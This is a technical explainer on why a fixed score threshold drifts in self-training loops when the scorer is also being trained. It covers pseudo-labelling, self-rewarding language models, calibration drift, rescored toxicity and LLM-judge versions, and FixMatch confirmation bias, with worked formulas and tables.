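# Fixed acceptance thresholds when the scorer is also being trained

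## The filter, the scorer and the training loop

Self-training means training a machine-learning model on data that the model itself produced or labelled, which saves much of the cost of human annotation. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) counts it among the earliest approaches to learning from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Large language models have brought it back into wide use. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems in which a model repeatedly generates training data, selects the better examples and trains on them, without continuing human supervision.

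Much of what a model produces is wrong, so these systems usually need a filter. In a simple and common one, a model scores every item and the system keeps those that reach a constant threshold, τ. This causes difficulty when the scoring model is itself being trained, because the threshold stays at 0.95, or at 4 out of 5, while the scorer changes from one pass to the next.

### The loop

The loop has five steps.

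1. Produce candidates. A candidate is any item that might enter the training set, such as an answer from a language model, or an unlabelled photograph together with the label that a classifier predicts for it.
2. Score them. The scorer, which may be a separate model or just a role that the main model plays, gives each candidate a number.
3. Keep the candidates with scores at or above τ and drop the rest.
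4. Train on what remains.
5. Go back to step 1 with the trained model. One full pass is a round.

The scorer can change only at step 4. When one network both produces and scores the candidates, the update meant to improve its answers also changes its scores, so step 2 of the next round runs on a different scale. Some designs avoid this with a frozen scorer, whose weights stay the same in all rounds. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) describes one for a model that learns to ask questions about images. The newest version of the model proposes the questions, but the initial version filters them in every round.

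*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the loop. In round t, the model, with parameters θₜ, writes an answer a to a question q. A function s(q, a) gives the answer a score between 0 and 1, and the loop keeps the pair if s(q, a) ≥ τ. Fine-tuning then makes the kept answers more probable, which yields θₜ₊₁. The scoring function has no index t, so the same answer to the same question gets the same score in every round. If the scorer is also being trained, it needs the index too and becomes sₜ(q, a). The same pair can then fail in round 1 and pass in round 2.

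Designs also differ in what happens to accepted items. In the standard algorithm that Amini and colleagues set out, an accepted item moves from the unlabelled pool to the training set with its predicted label, and the loop ends when the pool is empty or no more items pass. An error accepted in round 1 therefore stays in the training set. Other systems rescore the whole pool each round, so a later scorer can reject items that an earlier one accepted. Rounds also vary in length, from a single training step on one small batch of images to sampling thousands of answers and running a complete fine-tuning job.

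### Acceptance rate, accepted error rate and calibration

Suppose a round produces 100 candidates, 30 of them reach the threshold, and 3 of those 30 are wrong according to an answer key. The acceptance rate is the share of candidates that reach the threshold, here 30%. The accepted error rate is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, here 3 out of 30, or 10%. Amini and colleagues write the accepted error rate as a ratio: the share of all items that are both accepted and wrong (3%), divided by the share that are accepted (30%). They interpret it as a trade-off between how much data the filter accepts and how much error comes with it. The 70 rejected candidates may include many correct ones, which the accepted error rate does not count.

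The acceptance rate is much easier to measure than the accepted error rate. The loop has to track which items it keeps, so the acceptance rate can be found by counting them, though few papers report it for each round. Measuring the accepted error rate requires a standard from outside the loop, such as an answer key, human labels or a program that checks the result. The scorer's own scores cannot serve as that standard, because every accepted item has already met the threshold.

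A scorer is calibrated if its scores match the frequency of correct answers, so that P(correct | score = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. If the scorer is calibrated, every candidate that passes τ = 0.95 has at least a 95% chance of being right, so the expected error rate among accepted candidates is at most 5%. If τ was 0.95 in the earlier example of 30 accepted candidates, one or two should have been wrong. Three errors could be due to chance, but 3,000 errors among 30,000 accepted candidates would mean that the scorer was overconfident, which Guo and colleagues found to be common in modern neural networks.

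The definition above does not directly apply to scores that aren't probabilities, such as a language model's grade of 4 out of 5. But we can still measure what share of the answers graded 4 are good by an outside standard, and check whether that share is the same in round 3 as in round 1. Calibration drift is a change in that share from round to round, and it can affect any kind of score. When it occurs, a fixed τ no longer holds answers to the same standard in every round.

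### Selection by level and selection by rank

A threshold selects candidates by their absolute scores. The other common method produces several candidates for the same question and takes the highest-scoring one, so it uses only their ranking.

If four answers score 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.85 keeps only the top one, and so does picking the best of the four. If the scorer later adds 0.10 to every score, the threshold keeps two answers, while best-of-four still keeps the same one. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) uses best-of-K selection to train a language model. For each prompt, the model writes K responses, a reward model scores them, and only the top one goes into the training set, so the acceptance rate is always 1/K. Dong and colleagues point out that ranking makes the method less sensitive to the scale of the reward.

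Items can also be ranked across a whole pool. *Revisiting Self-Training with Regularized Pseudo-Labeling for Tabular Data* (2023) allows either a score above a threshold or a score in the top r% of all scores as the condition for accepting an item. The top-r% rule fixes the acceptance rate in advance, even if the scores shift.

Best-of-K ranks answers against each other, so a uniform shift in the scores doesn't affect which one it accepts. But it accepts an answer even when all K are bad, whereas a threshold can reject them all. Ranking also doesn't help if training changes the scorer's order for the worse. If the scorer learns to score long answers higher than correct ones, the top-ranked answer will be a long one. The error rate among accepted answers can therefore still change, even though the acceptance rate stays steady.

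### Three families of methods

**Pseudo-labelling** comes from classification, mostly of images. A pseudo-label is a label that a model predicts and that training then treats as correct. *Self-Training the Neurochaos Learning Algorithm* (2026) calls the version with a confidence threshold the most used form of self-training. The standard modern example is *FixMatch* (Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues, 2020). A classifier looks at a slightly flipped or shifted copy of an unlabelled image and assigns a probability to each class. If the highest probability is at least the threshold τ, set at 0.95 on every benchmark except ImageNet, that class becomes the pseudo-label. The classifier then trains to predict it from a heavily distorted copy of the same image. This is the purest case of a fixed τ with a changing scorer, because the scorer is the classifier being trained and its score is its own confidence.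 Sohn and colleagues note that confidence passes τ more often as training goes on.

**Expert iteration** began with board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) trains a neural network, the "apprentice", to imitate the moves of an "expert", a search procedure that looks many moves ahead in the game of Hex. The trained apprentice then guides the next search, which makes the expert stronger each round. The method uses no score threshold. For language models, the name now also covers a simpler routine of sampling many solutions, keeping the ones that a checker approves, fine-tuning on them and repeating. The checker usually stays fixed. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps a chain of reasoning if it ends in the known answer, and describes its "expert" as fixed. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) uses a program interpreter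 to compute the correct output for every program that the model proposes.

A checker of this kind gives 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so any threshold τ between 0 and 1 produces the same filter, as *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) points out. The acceptance rate equals the model's rate of correct answers. A solution that reaches the right answer by bad reasoning can still get through, but the standard stays fixed. Some related methods also train the scorer. *ReST-MCTS* (2024) trains a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its end, alongside the model that writes the solutions. We can learn little about these methods from results with frozen checkers, even though both are called expert iteration.

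**Self-rewarding** methods let a language model grade its own output. In the original version, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the model writes four responses to a prompt, then uses a grading prompt to score each one out of 5 three times and averages the results. The highest- and lowest-scored responses form a pair, and training teaches the model to prefer the first to the second. The improved model writes and grades in the next round, so the scorer changes every round. Responses are selected by rank, with no threshold, so a uniform rise in the scores would leave the pairs unchanged. A rise that reached the top of the scale would change them, because Yuan and colleagues discard pairs with equal scores, and a prompt whose four responses all get a 5 yields no pair. The method is relevant to fixed thresholds because its scores show what happens to a model's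 grades when the model trains on them. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a later theoretical paper, defines the score as the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response. It compares two responses by the difference between their scores, so adding the same amount to both does not affect the comparison.

*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same approach with a threshold. It starts with passages of human-written web text, and a model writes an instruction that each passage would answer. A model then rates every pair of instruction and passage on a 5-point scale, and pairs that score at or above a cutoff k become training data. The model trained on those pairs rates the whole collection again, and the cutoff applies to the new ratings, so the scorer changes between rounds. In the second round, 195,043 of 502,133 pairs scored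 at least 4, an acceptance rate of 39%. The paper's table of data statistics does not include the matching count for the first round, so it is not clear from the table whether the rate rose or fell.

Other systems use a trained judge's scores directly in training, without a filter. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one model proposes questions, solves them and judges both. The judge grades questions and answers against strict rubrics without an answer key, and its grades serve as rewards for the other two roles. Part of the judge's own training rewards it for output that a program can parse, which keeps the loop running but doesn't ensure that the grades are correct.

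### Two opposite expectations

Training may make the scorer a better judge, since a model that has learned to answer well may also recognise good answers more reliably. The filter would then improve along with the model, and freezing the scorer would only limit that improvement. Yuan and colleagues argued for this, and reported that their model's grading improved together with its answers. Li and colleagues designed their second round on the same assumption.

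Training can also raise the scorer's scores without making them more accurate. A model that trains on its own accepted output becomes more confident in similar output, right or wrong, so more of it passes the same threshold τ. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that acceptance scores can rise as errors are reinforced, and that graders may become more permissive while capability does not improve. For this reason, *FreeMatch* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) argues that the threshold in pseudo-labelling should rise with the model's confidence.

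In the earlier example, 30 of 100 candidates reached the threshold. If 45 reach it in the next round, the model may be writing better answers and the scorer may be ranking them better. If 2 of those 45 are wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is about 4%. Alternatively, the same 100 candidates may have received higher scores, which is score inflation. The 15 additional answers are then ones the filter rejected a round earlier. If 6 of them are wrong, the accepted set contains 9 errors and its error rate has doubled to 20%. The acceptance rate is 45% in both cases, but it is inflated in the second. Both changes can also happen in the same run, since a scorer may get better at ranking answers while its scores drift upward. A best-of-K rule would then benefit from the better ranking, while a fixed threshold would also accept more of the weaker answers.

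## Why the acceptance rate moves when the threshold does not

The acceptance rate in round t is the probability that the scorer of that round gives a candidate of that round a score of τ or more:

Aₜ = P(sₜ(x) ≥ τ), with x drawn from Dₜ

Here x is a candidate, sₜ is the scorer in round t, and Dₜ is the distribution of candidates produced in that round. The threshold has no index because it is the same in every round. The acceptance rate Aₜ can change because the candidates changed, the scorer changed, or both. Counting the kept items cannot separate the two effects.

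### Splitting a rise between scorer and candidates

A team that has saved the candidates and the model weights from an earlier round can separate them by scoring both sets of candidates with both scorers. Suppose the acceptance rates come out like this:

| | Old candidates | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Old scorer | 20% | 30% |
| New scorer | 45% | 60% |

The loop produces only two of these numbers, the 20% from the old round and the 60% from the new one. The other two require extra scoring runs.

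The acceptance rate rose by 40 points, from 20% to 60%. Under the old scorer, the new candidates raise it from 20% to 30%, and switching to the new scorer then adds 30 points. Switching the scorer first raises the rate from 20% to 45%, and the new candidates then add 15 points. The candidates' share is 10 points in the first order and 15 in the second because 5 of the 40 points appear only when both things change (60 − 45 − 30 + 20 = 5). This could happen if the new scorer gives especially high scores to the new model's writing style. Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 points for the candidates and 27.5 for the scorer, but averaging is a convention, and the data give no reason to prefer it. Reporting all four rates (20%, 30%, 45% and 60%) is safer.

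Neither split proves that anything improved. For example, the new candidates gain 10 points under the old scorer, but that scorer selected the data the model trained on. Training therefore pushed the model towards whatever the scorer rated highly, including answers it overrated. If it overrated long answers, the new model will write longer answers and pass more often without getting any more of them right.

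The 25 points that the new scorer adds on the old candidates are just as ambiguous, because the four percentages are the same whether or not the newly accepted answers are correct. If nearly all of them are correct, the old scorer was too strict and the update corrected that. If many are wrong, the acceptance rate is inflated.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) applies similar reasoning to companies that monitor a chatbot with a language-model judge. When the average score falls, either the chatbot got worse or the judge changed. To tell which, Li has the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items with human labels. Changes to the chatbot don't affect these items, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. The items correspond to the column of old candidates in the table above, but their human labels also show whether the judge moved towards or away from human opinion.

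The design of the loop limits how much each cause can contribute. With a frozen scorer, the two rows of the table are identical and all movement comes from the candidates. Pseudo-labelling is nearly the opposite case, because the pool of unlabelled images stays the same and mainly the classifier's confidence in them changes. If accepted items also leave the pool, everything still in it at round 2 scored below τ in round 1, so every acceptance after round 1 is due to a change in the scorer.

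### A scorer that only becomes more confident

Wang and colleagues, in the paper that introduced FreeMatch, work out the acceptance rate exactly for a very simple classifier. Each item is a single number x. Half of the items belong to class −1, where x follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. The other half belong to class +1, with a larger mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The scorer is a logistic curve centred on the midpoint m between the two means:

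s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x − m)))

The score s(x) is the classifier's confidence that the item belongs to class +1, and 1 − s(x) is its confidence in class −1. The steepness β sets how quickly confidence grows with distance from the midpoint. Most scores are near 0.5 when β is small, and nearly all are close to 0 or 1 when it is large. The filter labels an item +1 if s(x) is above τ, labels it −1 if s(x) is below 1 − τ, and drops the rest.

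Solving s(x) = τ for x shows where the filter cuts. It accepts items whose distance from the midpoint is more than

c = (1/β) · log(τ/(1 − τ))

Expressed as log-odds, the threshold is ln(τ/(1 − τ)), or 2.94 for τ = 0.95. This value stays constant if τ does, but the cut-off c also depends on β. If β doubles, c moves halfway to the midpoint, where the two classes overlap most.

Let d = (μ₂ − μ₁)/2 be half the distance between the class means, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The theorem then gives the share of items that receive the label +1:

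P(label +1) = ½ Φ((d − c)/σ₂) + ½ Φ((−d − c)/σ₁)

The first term counts the items of class +1 that are labeled correctly, and the second counts the items of class −1 that lie far enough on the wrong side to be labeled +1. Exchanging σ₁ and σ₂ gives the share of items labeled −1, and the acceptance rate is the sum of the two shares. If both classes have the same standard deviation σ, the acceptance rate simplifies to Φ((d − c)/σ) + Φ((−d − c)/σ). The accepted error rate is the second term divided by this sum.

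For a worked case, put the class means at −1 and +1, with both standard deviations at 1 and τ = 0.95, so that d = 1 and c = 2.94/β. At β = 2 the cut-off is 1.47. Correctly labelled items make up Φ(−0.47) = 31.8% of the pool and wrongly labelled ones Φ(−2.47) = 0.7%. The acceptance rate is 32.5%, and about 2.1% of the accepted items are wrong. The same calculation for other values of β gives:

| β | Cut-off c | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate | Correct among items scored exactly 0.95 |
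|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.94 | 2.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |
| 2 | 1.47 | 32.5% | 2.1% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 0.74 | 64.5% | 6.4% | 81.3% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 85.8% | 11.4% | 64.3% |

These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run. The classifier's accuracy over the whole pool is 84.1% in every row, because it predicts +1 whenever x is above 0, whatever the value of β. So the acceptance rate rises from 2.6% to 85.8% without the classifier getting any more items right. If β grew without limit, the filter would accept everything, and the error rate among accepted items would reach the classifier's error rate over the whole pool, 15.9%.

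The last column shows calibration drift. By Bayes' rule, the true probability that an item at x belongs to class +1 in this example is 1/(1 + exp(−2x)), which is the scorer's own formula with β = 2. The scorer is therefore calibrated only at β = 2. At β = 1 it is underconfident. Items it scores at 0.95 are right 99.7% of the time, so the filter rejects many items that have at least a 95% chance of being right. As β increases from 1 to 2, acceptance rises from 2.6% to 32.5%, which corrects this. Beyond β = 2, the filter also accepts items with less than a 95% chance of being right, which inflates the acceptance rate.

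As β rises, the newly accepted items have a much higher error rate than the accepted set as a whole. Between β = 2 and β = 4, the filter accepts another 32% of the pool, and about 11% of those items have the wrong label. Between β = 4 and β = 10, it accepts another 21%, of which about 27% are wrong. The overall error rate is lower because the accepted set also includes many safe items far above the threshold, and it passes 5% only when β reaches about 3.2. By then, items scored exactly 0.95 are right only 86% of the time. Checking items just above the threshold would therefore reveal the drift sooner than checking only that the accepted data contain fewer than 5% errors.

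The extra data may still be worth having. In a pool of 1,000 items, raising β from 2 to 4 increases the number of correct labels from 318 to 604 and the number of wrong ones from 7 to 41. The formula does not cover training, so it cannot be used to predict whether a model learns more from the larger, noisier set.

A change in the candidates can produce the same acceptance rate as a change in β. If β stays at 2 and the class means move from −1 and +1 to −1.5 and +1.5, as would happen if the items became easier to tell apart, acceptance rises from 32.5% to 51.3%. The error rate among accepted items falls to 0.3%, and the classifier's accuracy rises to 93.3%. If the means instead stay at −1 and +1 and β rises to 2.88, acceptance is also 51.3%, but 4.2% of the accepted items are wrong and accuracy remains 84.1%. A log of only the number of accepted items would look the same in both cases.

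A change in β can also alter the class balance of the accepted data. Suppose the two classes are equally common, but class −1 has a standard deviation of 0.5 while class +1 keeps its standard deviation of 1. At β = 2, 15.9% of the pool is accepted with the label +1 and 9.0% with −1. At β = 4, the shares are 30.2% and 37.1%, so −1 becomes the more common label. Wang and colleagues warn that a higher τ makes such imbalance worse. In this example, with β = 2, raising τ to 0.99 leaves 4.9% of the pool with the label +1 and 0.3% with −1.

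In this deliberately simple model, the decision boundary never moves. The order of the items by score never changes either, because s(x) increases with x for every β, so selection by rank would be unaffected. In a real network, training also shifts the boundary and reorders items. The theorem also assumes that β grows, which Wang and colleagues expect because a model becomes more confident as it trains. Holding the cut-off at 1.47 would require raising τ to 0.997 at β = 4 and to 0.9999996 at β = 10.

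### The same text under an updated toxicity scorer

Perspective API, used in content moderation, provides a real case in which only the scorer changed. It is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores text for toxicity between 0 and 1. Researchers have used it to remove toxic text from training data and to grade language models. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Jigsaw retrained the underlying model from time to time without letting users choose a version.

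Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt and a continuation. The published scores date from before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with the service in February 2023 and applied the same threshold, counting a prompt as toxic if it scored above 0.5.

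| | Published scores | Rescored in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 (22.0%) | 11,676 (11.8%) |
| Prompts at or below 0.5 | 77,272 (78.0%) | 87,475 (88.2%) |
| Average prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%. (Pozzobon and colleagues report 49% in their text, and Hartmann and colleagues repeat it, but the counts work out to 46%.) About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. Scores can therefore drift down as well as up. The effect on a filter depends on which side of the threshold it keeps. The acceptance rate of a filter that collects toxic examples would have fallen by almost half. A filter that keeps only clean text would have accepted 88% of the prompts instead of 78%, although no prompt had changed.

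Part of this fall may come from how the collection was built. It contains 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the score range, based on the scores at the time. Highly toxic sentences are rare on the web, so this method picks up many sentences that the old model had overrated, and almost any new model would score those lower. After rescoring, only 5,228 full sentences remained in the top quarter.

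But scores also fell on text that nobody had selected in this way. UDDIA is a method for making language models less toxic, and its developers had published results only a few months earlier. Their main measure is the highest toxicity score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all prompts. Rescoring the same continuations lowered this average from 33.2% to 23.6%. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement from the service that would explain so large a change.

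The drop was not uniform, so it also affected comparisons between models. The HELM benchmark had graded 37 language models as they were added, using different versions of the scorer for different models. After rescoring, 13 models had a different share of toxic outputs, and there were 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd (first is least toxic). A training loop that compares acceptance rates between rounds has the same problem if its scorer changed in between.

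The new scorer seems to have unlearned some crude associations. Many of the prompts it cleared contained words such as "black" and "white", foreign names, or technical terms such as "Bitcoin", while the newly flagged prompts with the largest score changes tended to contain slurs. However, the study compares one set of machine scores with another and has no fresh human labels, so it doesn't show how many of the 10,000 changes were corrections.

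Perspective API closes on 31 December 2026. After that, nobody will be able to score old text with it, so the missing cells of a two-by-two table can no longer be filled in. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets as a fixed baseline. The same difficulty can arise with the services that replace Perspective. In *Moderation*, the documentation for its content filter, OpenAI tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model and that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibration.

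### Updated language-model judges

The scores that language models give to text also shift when developers replace the models with newer versions. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested a common belief that newer judges are stricter by having older and newer versions of several models score 348 machine-learning research proposals with the same grading prompt. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. On the larger set of proposals, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, and the two versions disagreed in 33% of cases about which side of the decision boundary a proposal fell on.

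Other work also finds no consistent direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured how five version updates affected essay scoring and found that both the sign and the size of the shift varied, even between successive updates in one model family. In *QuantiBias* (2026), when a Gemini judge rescored the same answers on a later day, the share it labelled as endorsements fell from 12.5% to 8.5% in one group and rose from 18.9% to 20.4% in another. Changing the instructions alone can also shift scores. When Li told the same Gemini model to grade more strictly, its overall scores for a set of summaries fell by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

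Zhang and Yang distinguish three ways in which a judge can change. If the origin of the scale moves, all scores rise or fall together, and the acceptance rate at a fixed threshold moves with them, while the ranking stays the same. If the judge reweights its criteria, the ranking changes, so the accepted set can change even when the acceptance rate hardly does. If the judge loses resolution, it gives most items the same score. Mistral-Small 3.2, for example, gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. A threshold at or just below the common score then accepts nearly everything, and one just above it accepts almost nothing.

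The average score can stay almost the same while the ranking of proposals changes. On the larger set of proposals, Google's Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3, a difference that could be due to chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. With a threshold in the upper part of the scale, Gemma 4 could therefore accept more strong proposals and fewer weak ones than Gemma 3, with little change in the total number accepted.

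A language model that samples its answers can score the same item differently each time, so an item can cross the threshold even without an update. Between the two Qwen versions, 37% of the top-ranked 30% of proposals changed. Zhang and Yang had each version score the pool twice to measure the sampling noise, and found that the update accounted for only about 12 of those 37 percentage points.

The judges in these studies were new releases from their developers, not models trained on data they had accepted themselves, so the results show how far scores can move on the same items but not which way a training loop will move them. A more lenient scorer can also be a better one. Zhang and Yang included some proposals with known flaws and some without, and Qwen 3.5 scored the sound ones too low. Qwen 3.6 gave higher scores overall, yet the gap between its scores for sound and flawed proposals was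 3.17 standard deviations, up from 1.88 for Qwen 3.5.

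## Pseudo-labelling: training on accepted labels raises confidence

The toxicity scorer and the language-model judges changed because their developers replaced them, whereas in pseudo-labelling the scorer changes at every training step because the classifier that scores the images also trains on the ones that pass. The arithmetic of a single step shows which way its scores tend to move.

### One FixMatch step

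FixMatch, the method of Sohn and colleagues, takes its pseudo-labels from weakly altered copies of images and trains on strongly altered copies. Each step uses 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images. The weak alteration flips an image half of the time and shifts it by up to 12.5%, while the strong one may rotate it, change its colours and cut out a patch. With a threshold of τ = 0.95, an image whose highest class probability is 0.96 is accepted, and training treats its label as certain (a "hard" label).

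The classifier then makes a second prediction on the strongly altered copy. The loss for the image is −log p, where p is the probability that this prediction gives to the pseudo-label. Images that failed the threshold have a loss of zero. The labelled images have an ordinary loss based on their true labels. One update of the weights reduces the sum of the average loss on the labelled images and the average loss on the unlabelled images.

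The average loss for the unlabelled images is their total loss divided by 448, not by the number of images that passed. If 45 images pass, the unlabelled data have about a tenth of the influence they would have if all 448 did. The acceptance rate therefore also controls how much the unlabelled data count. Earlier methods raised the weight of the unlabelled data on a schedule. Sohn and colleagues found this unnecessary, because few images pass at first and more do later.

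FixMatch does not store its pseudo-labels, so a later step can reject or relabel an image that an earlier step mislabelled. Whether that happens depends on how training on the wrong label changed the classifier.

### Why every accepted label raises its own score

Before it outputs probabilities, the classifier computes a raw number z for each class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σ exp(zᵢ). If the pseudo-label is class k, the loss is L = −log pₖ, and its derivatives are

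∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ, for every other class j

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its derivative. Since pₖ − 1 is negative, the logit of the chosen class rises and all the others fall. This happens whether or not the chosen class is correct, because neither formula includes the true class.

Suppose a weakly altered photograph scores 0.96 for "dog" and passes the threshold. On the strongly altered copy, the classifier gives 0.60 to dog, 0.30 to cat and 0.10 to horse. A step of size 1 on the logits adds 0.40 to the dog logit and subtracts 0.30 from cat and 0.10 from horse, which raises the probability of dog from 0.60 to 0.74. If the animal is really a cat, the update is the same, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.30 to 0.18.

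Real training changes the logits indirectly, by updating the network's weights. A small enough step on a single image still raises pₖ, because the step lowers the loss and the loss depends only on pₖ. In a batch, training on the other images can lower pₖ. The update also raises confidence on the strongly altered copy, while the filter will next score a weakly altered one. The two copies look alike and go through the same weights, so we expect both scores to rise, but the algebra doesn't guarantee it.

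The strong alteration makes the push larger. In plain pseudo-labelling, the classifier trains on the same view of the image that it scored, so pₖ is at least 0.95 and the push on its logit is at most 0.05, compared with 0.40 in the example above.

The hard label drives confidence all the way to 1. If the target were the classifier's own first prediction, q, the derivative would be pⱼ − qⱼ, and confidence would stop rising once the second prediction also reached 0.96. Some methods use sharpening, which raises the prediction's confidence without making it certain. With two classes and a typical temperature setting of 0.5, sharpening turns 0.96 into 0.998. Sohn and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between sharpened and hard labels when they also used a confidence threshold.

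Suppose the classifier cannot tell apart 100 images, of which 96 show dogs and 4 show cats. If it trains on the true labels, the average loss is lowest when it gives dog a probability of 0.96, which is the calibrated score. If it trains on pseudo-labels, all 100 images are accepted as dogs, and the average loss is lowest at a probability of 1. As the score rises towards 1, it implies almost no errors, but 4% of the accepted labels in this group are still wrong. Training is also likely to raise the scores of similar images just below the threshold, because those scores depend on the same weights. If the score for a group with 15% cats rises from 0.85 to above 0.95 in this way, the filter accepts the whole group, including the cats labelled as dogs.

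Sohn and colleagues describe pseudo-labelling with hard labels as closely related to entropy minimisation, an older method that trains a classifier to lower the entropy of its predictions on unlabelled data. The entropy of a prediction, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. Wang and colleagues note that minimising it favours confident predictions regardless of the class predicted. The losses for both methods are lowest when one class has a probability of 1, and neither contains the true label. The threshold limits the effect to images on which the classifier is already confident.

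### Confirmation bias

Researchers call it confirmation bias when a classifier trains on its own wrong labels and becomes more confident in them. Sohn and colleagues take the term from a 2019 paper on pseudo-labelling by Arazo and colleagues. *Dual Cross-image Semantic Consistency with Self-aware Pseudo Labeling* (Wu, Wang and Cui, 2025) describes the same problem in medical imaging, where a model labels every point of a scan as organ or background. Wrong labels increase the model's confidence in wrong predictions, and accuracy then falls.

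Sohn and colleagues trained FixMatch with eight different thresholds on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, using 250 labelled images. At the end of each run, they measured how many unlabelled images passed the threshold and how many of those had the wrong label.

| Threshold τ | Error rate on test images | Acceptance rate | Accepted error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6.40% | 100.00% | 6.39% |
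| 0.50 | 5.87% | 100.00% | 5.40% |
| 0.75 | 5.09% | 99.82% | 5.35% |
| 0.85 | 5.12% | 99.31% | 4.32% |
| 0.90 | 4.90% | 99.21% | 3.85% |
| 0.95 | 4.84% | 98.13% | 3.47% |
| 0.97 | 5.00% | 96.35% | 2.30% |
| 0.99 | 5.05% | 92.14% | 2.06% |

(Anyone quoting these figures should know that the paper calls the acceptance rate the "mask rate" and describes it as the share of images masked out. Its formula counts the images that reach the threshold.)

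By the end of training, a threshold of τ = 0.95 rejects fewer than 2% of the images. Yet wrong labels that pass make up 3.4% of the pool in that run, compared with 6.4% in the run with τ = 0.25. The images rejected at the end can't account for the whole difference, because even if all of them were wrong, the total would be only 5.3%. The rest must come from what the two classifiers learned earlier, when the stricter threshold kept out more wrong labels. Confirmation bias predicts this, although each row is a single run and the differences are small.

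Results with very few labels also depend heavily on how training starts. Sohn and colleagues ran FixMatch five times on the same 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, changing only the random seed, and the final error rate ranged from 5.46% to 13.32%. With only one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% when the ten images were highly typical of their classes, but accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing, when they were outliers. Training that starts badly enough apparently doesn't correct itself, though these experiments did not track which wrong labels passed the threshold.

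### Early in training: too few labels pass

Early in training, a high fixed threshold has the opposite problem of rejecting almost every unlabelled image, because an untrained classifier rarely assigns 95% confidence to any label. The classifier then learns mainly from the few labelled images.

Zhu, Ke and Lau (2023), in *Towards Self-Adaptive Pseudo-Label Filtering for Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained FixMatch on CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart to CIFAR-10, for 300 epochs with 2,500 labelled images and a constant threshold of 0.95. Between about epochs 20 and 40, the loss on the labelled images kept falling while the loss on the test images rose, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Zhu and colleagues argue that by the time more unlabelled images pass the threshold, the labelled ones may already have fixed the boundaries between classes, and the new pseudo-labels then mostly repeat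 those boundaries.

The test loss may have risen because the classifier made the same mistakes with more confidence, rather than because it got more images wrong. That would be about as bad for a threshold filter, which accepts mistakes made with high confidence.

The early phase also seems to slow training. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with 400 labelled CIFAR-100 images, FixMatch had an error rate of 60.6% after 800 epochs and 52.4% after 2,000. Sohn and colleagues had reported 48.9% after about 10,000 epochs, with larger batches. Longer training therefore makes up for part of the slow start. In the 800-epoch setting, raising the threshold gradually from 0 to 0.95 lowered the error rate to about 55%, which suggests that early rejection caused some of the extra error.

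However, accepting more labels early does not always improve results. FlexMatch, which lowers the threshold for classes the model is learning slowly, did worse than FixMatch on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. *SoftMatch* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the many wrong labels FlexMatch accepted early in training.

### Late in training: nearly everything passes

The acceptance rate rises during training, and on CIFAR-10 most of that rise reflects real improvement. A classifier trained only on the 250 labelled images has an error rate of about 40%, compared with about 5% for one trained with FixMatch. An acceptance rate of 98% would be worrying for the first classifier because it is far above that classifier's accuracy, but it is close to the accuracy of the FixMatch classifier.

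A simple inequality links the two figures. The filter can't accept more correct labels than the classifier produces. If A is the acceptance rate, e the accepted error rate and a the classifier's accuracy on the pool, then A(1 − e) ≤ a, and so

e ≥ 1 − a/A

For the run with τ = 0.95, the bound is 1 − 95.16/98.13 = 3.0%, using test accuracy in place of accuracy on the pool. The measured rate was 3.5%, which is close to the bound because almost every correct label had passed by then.

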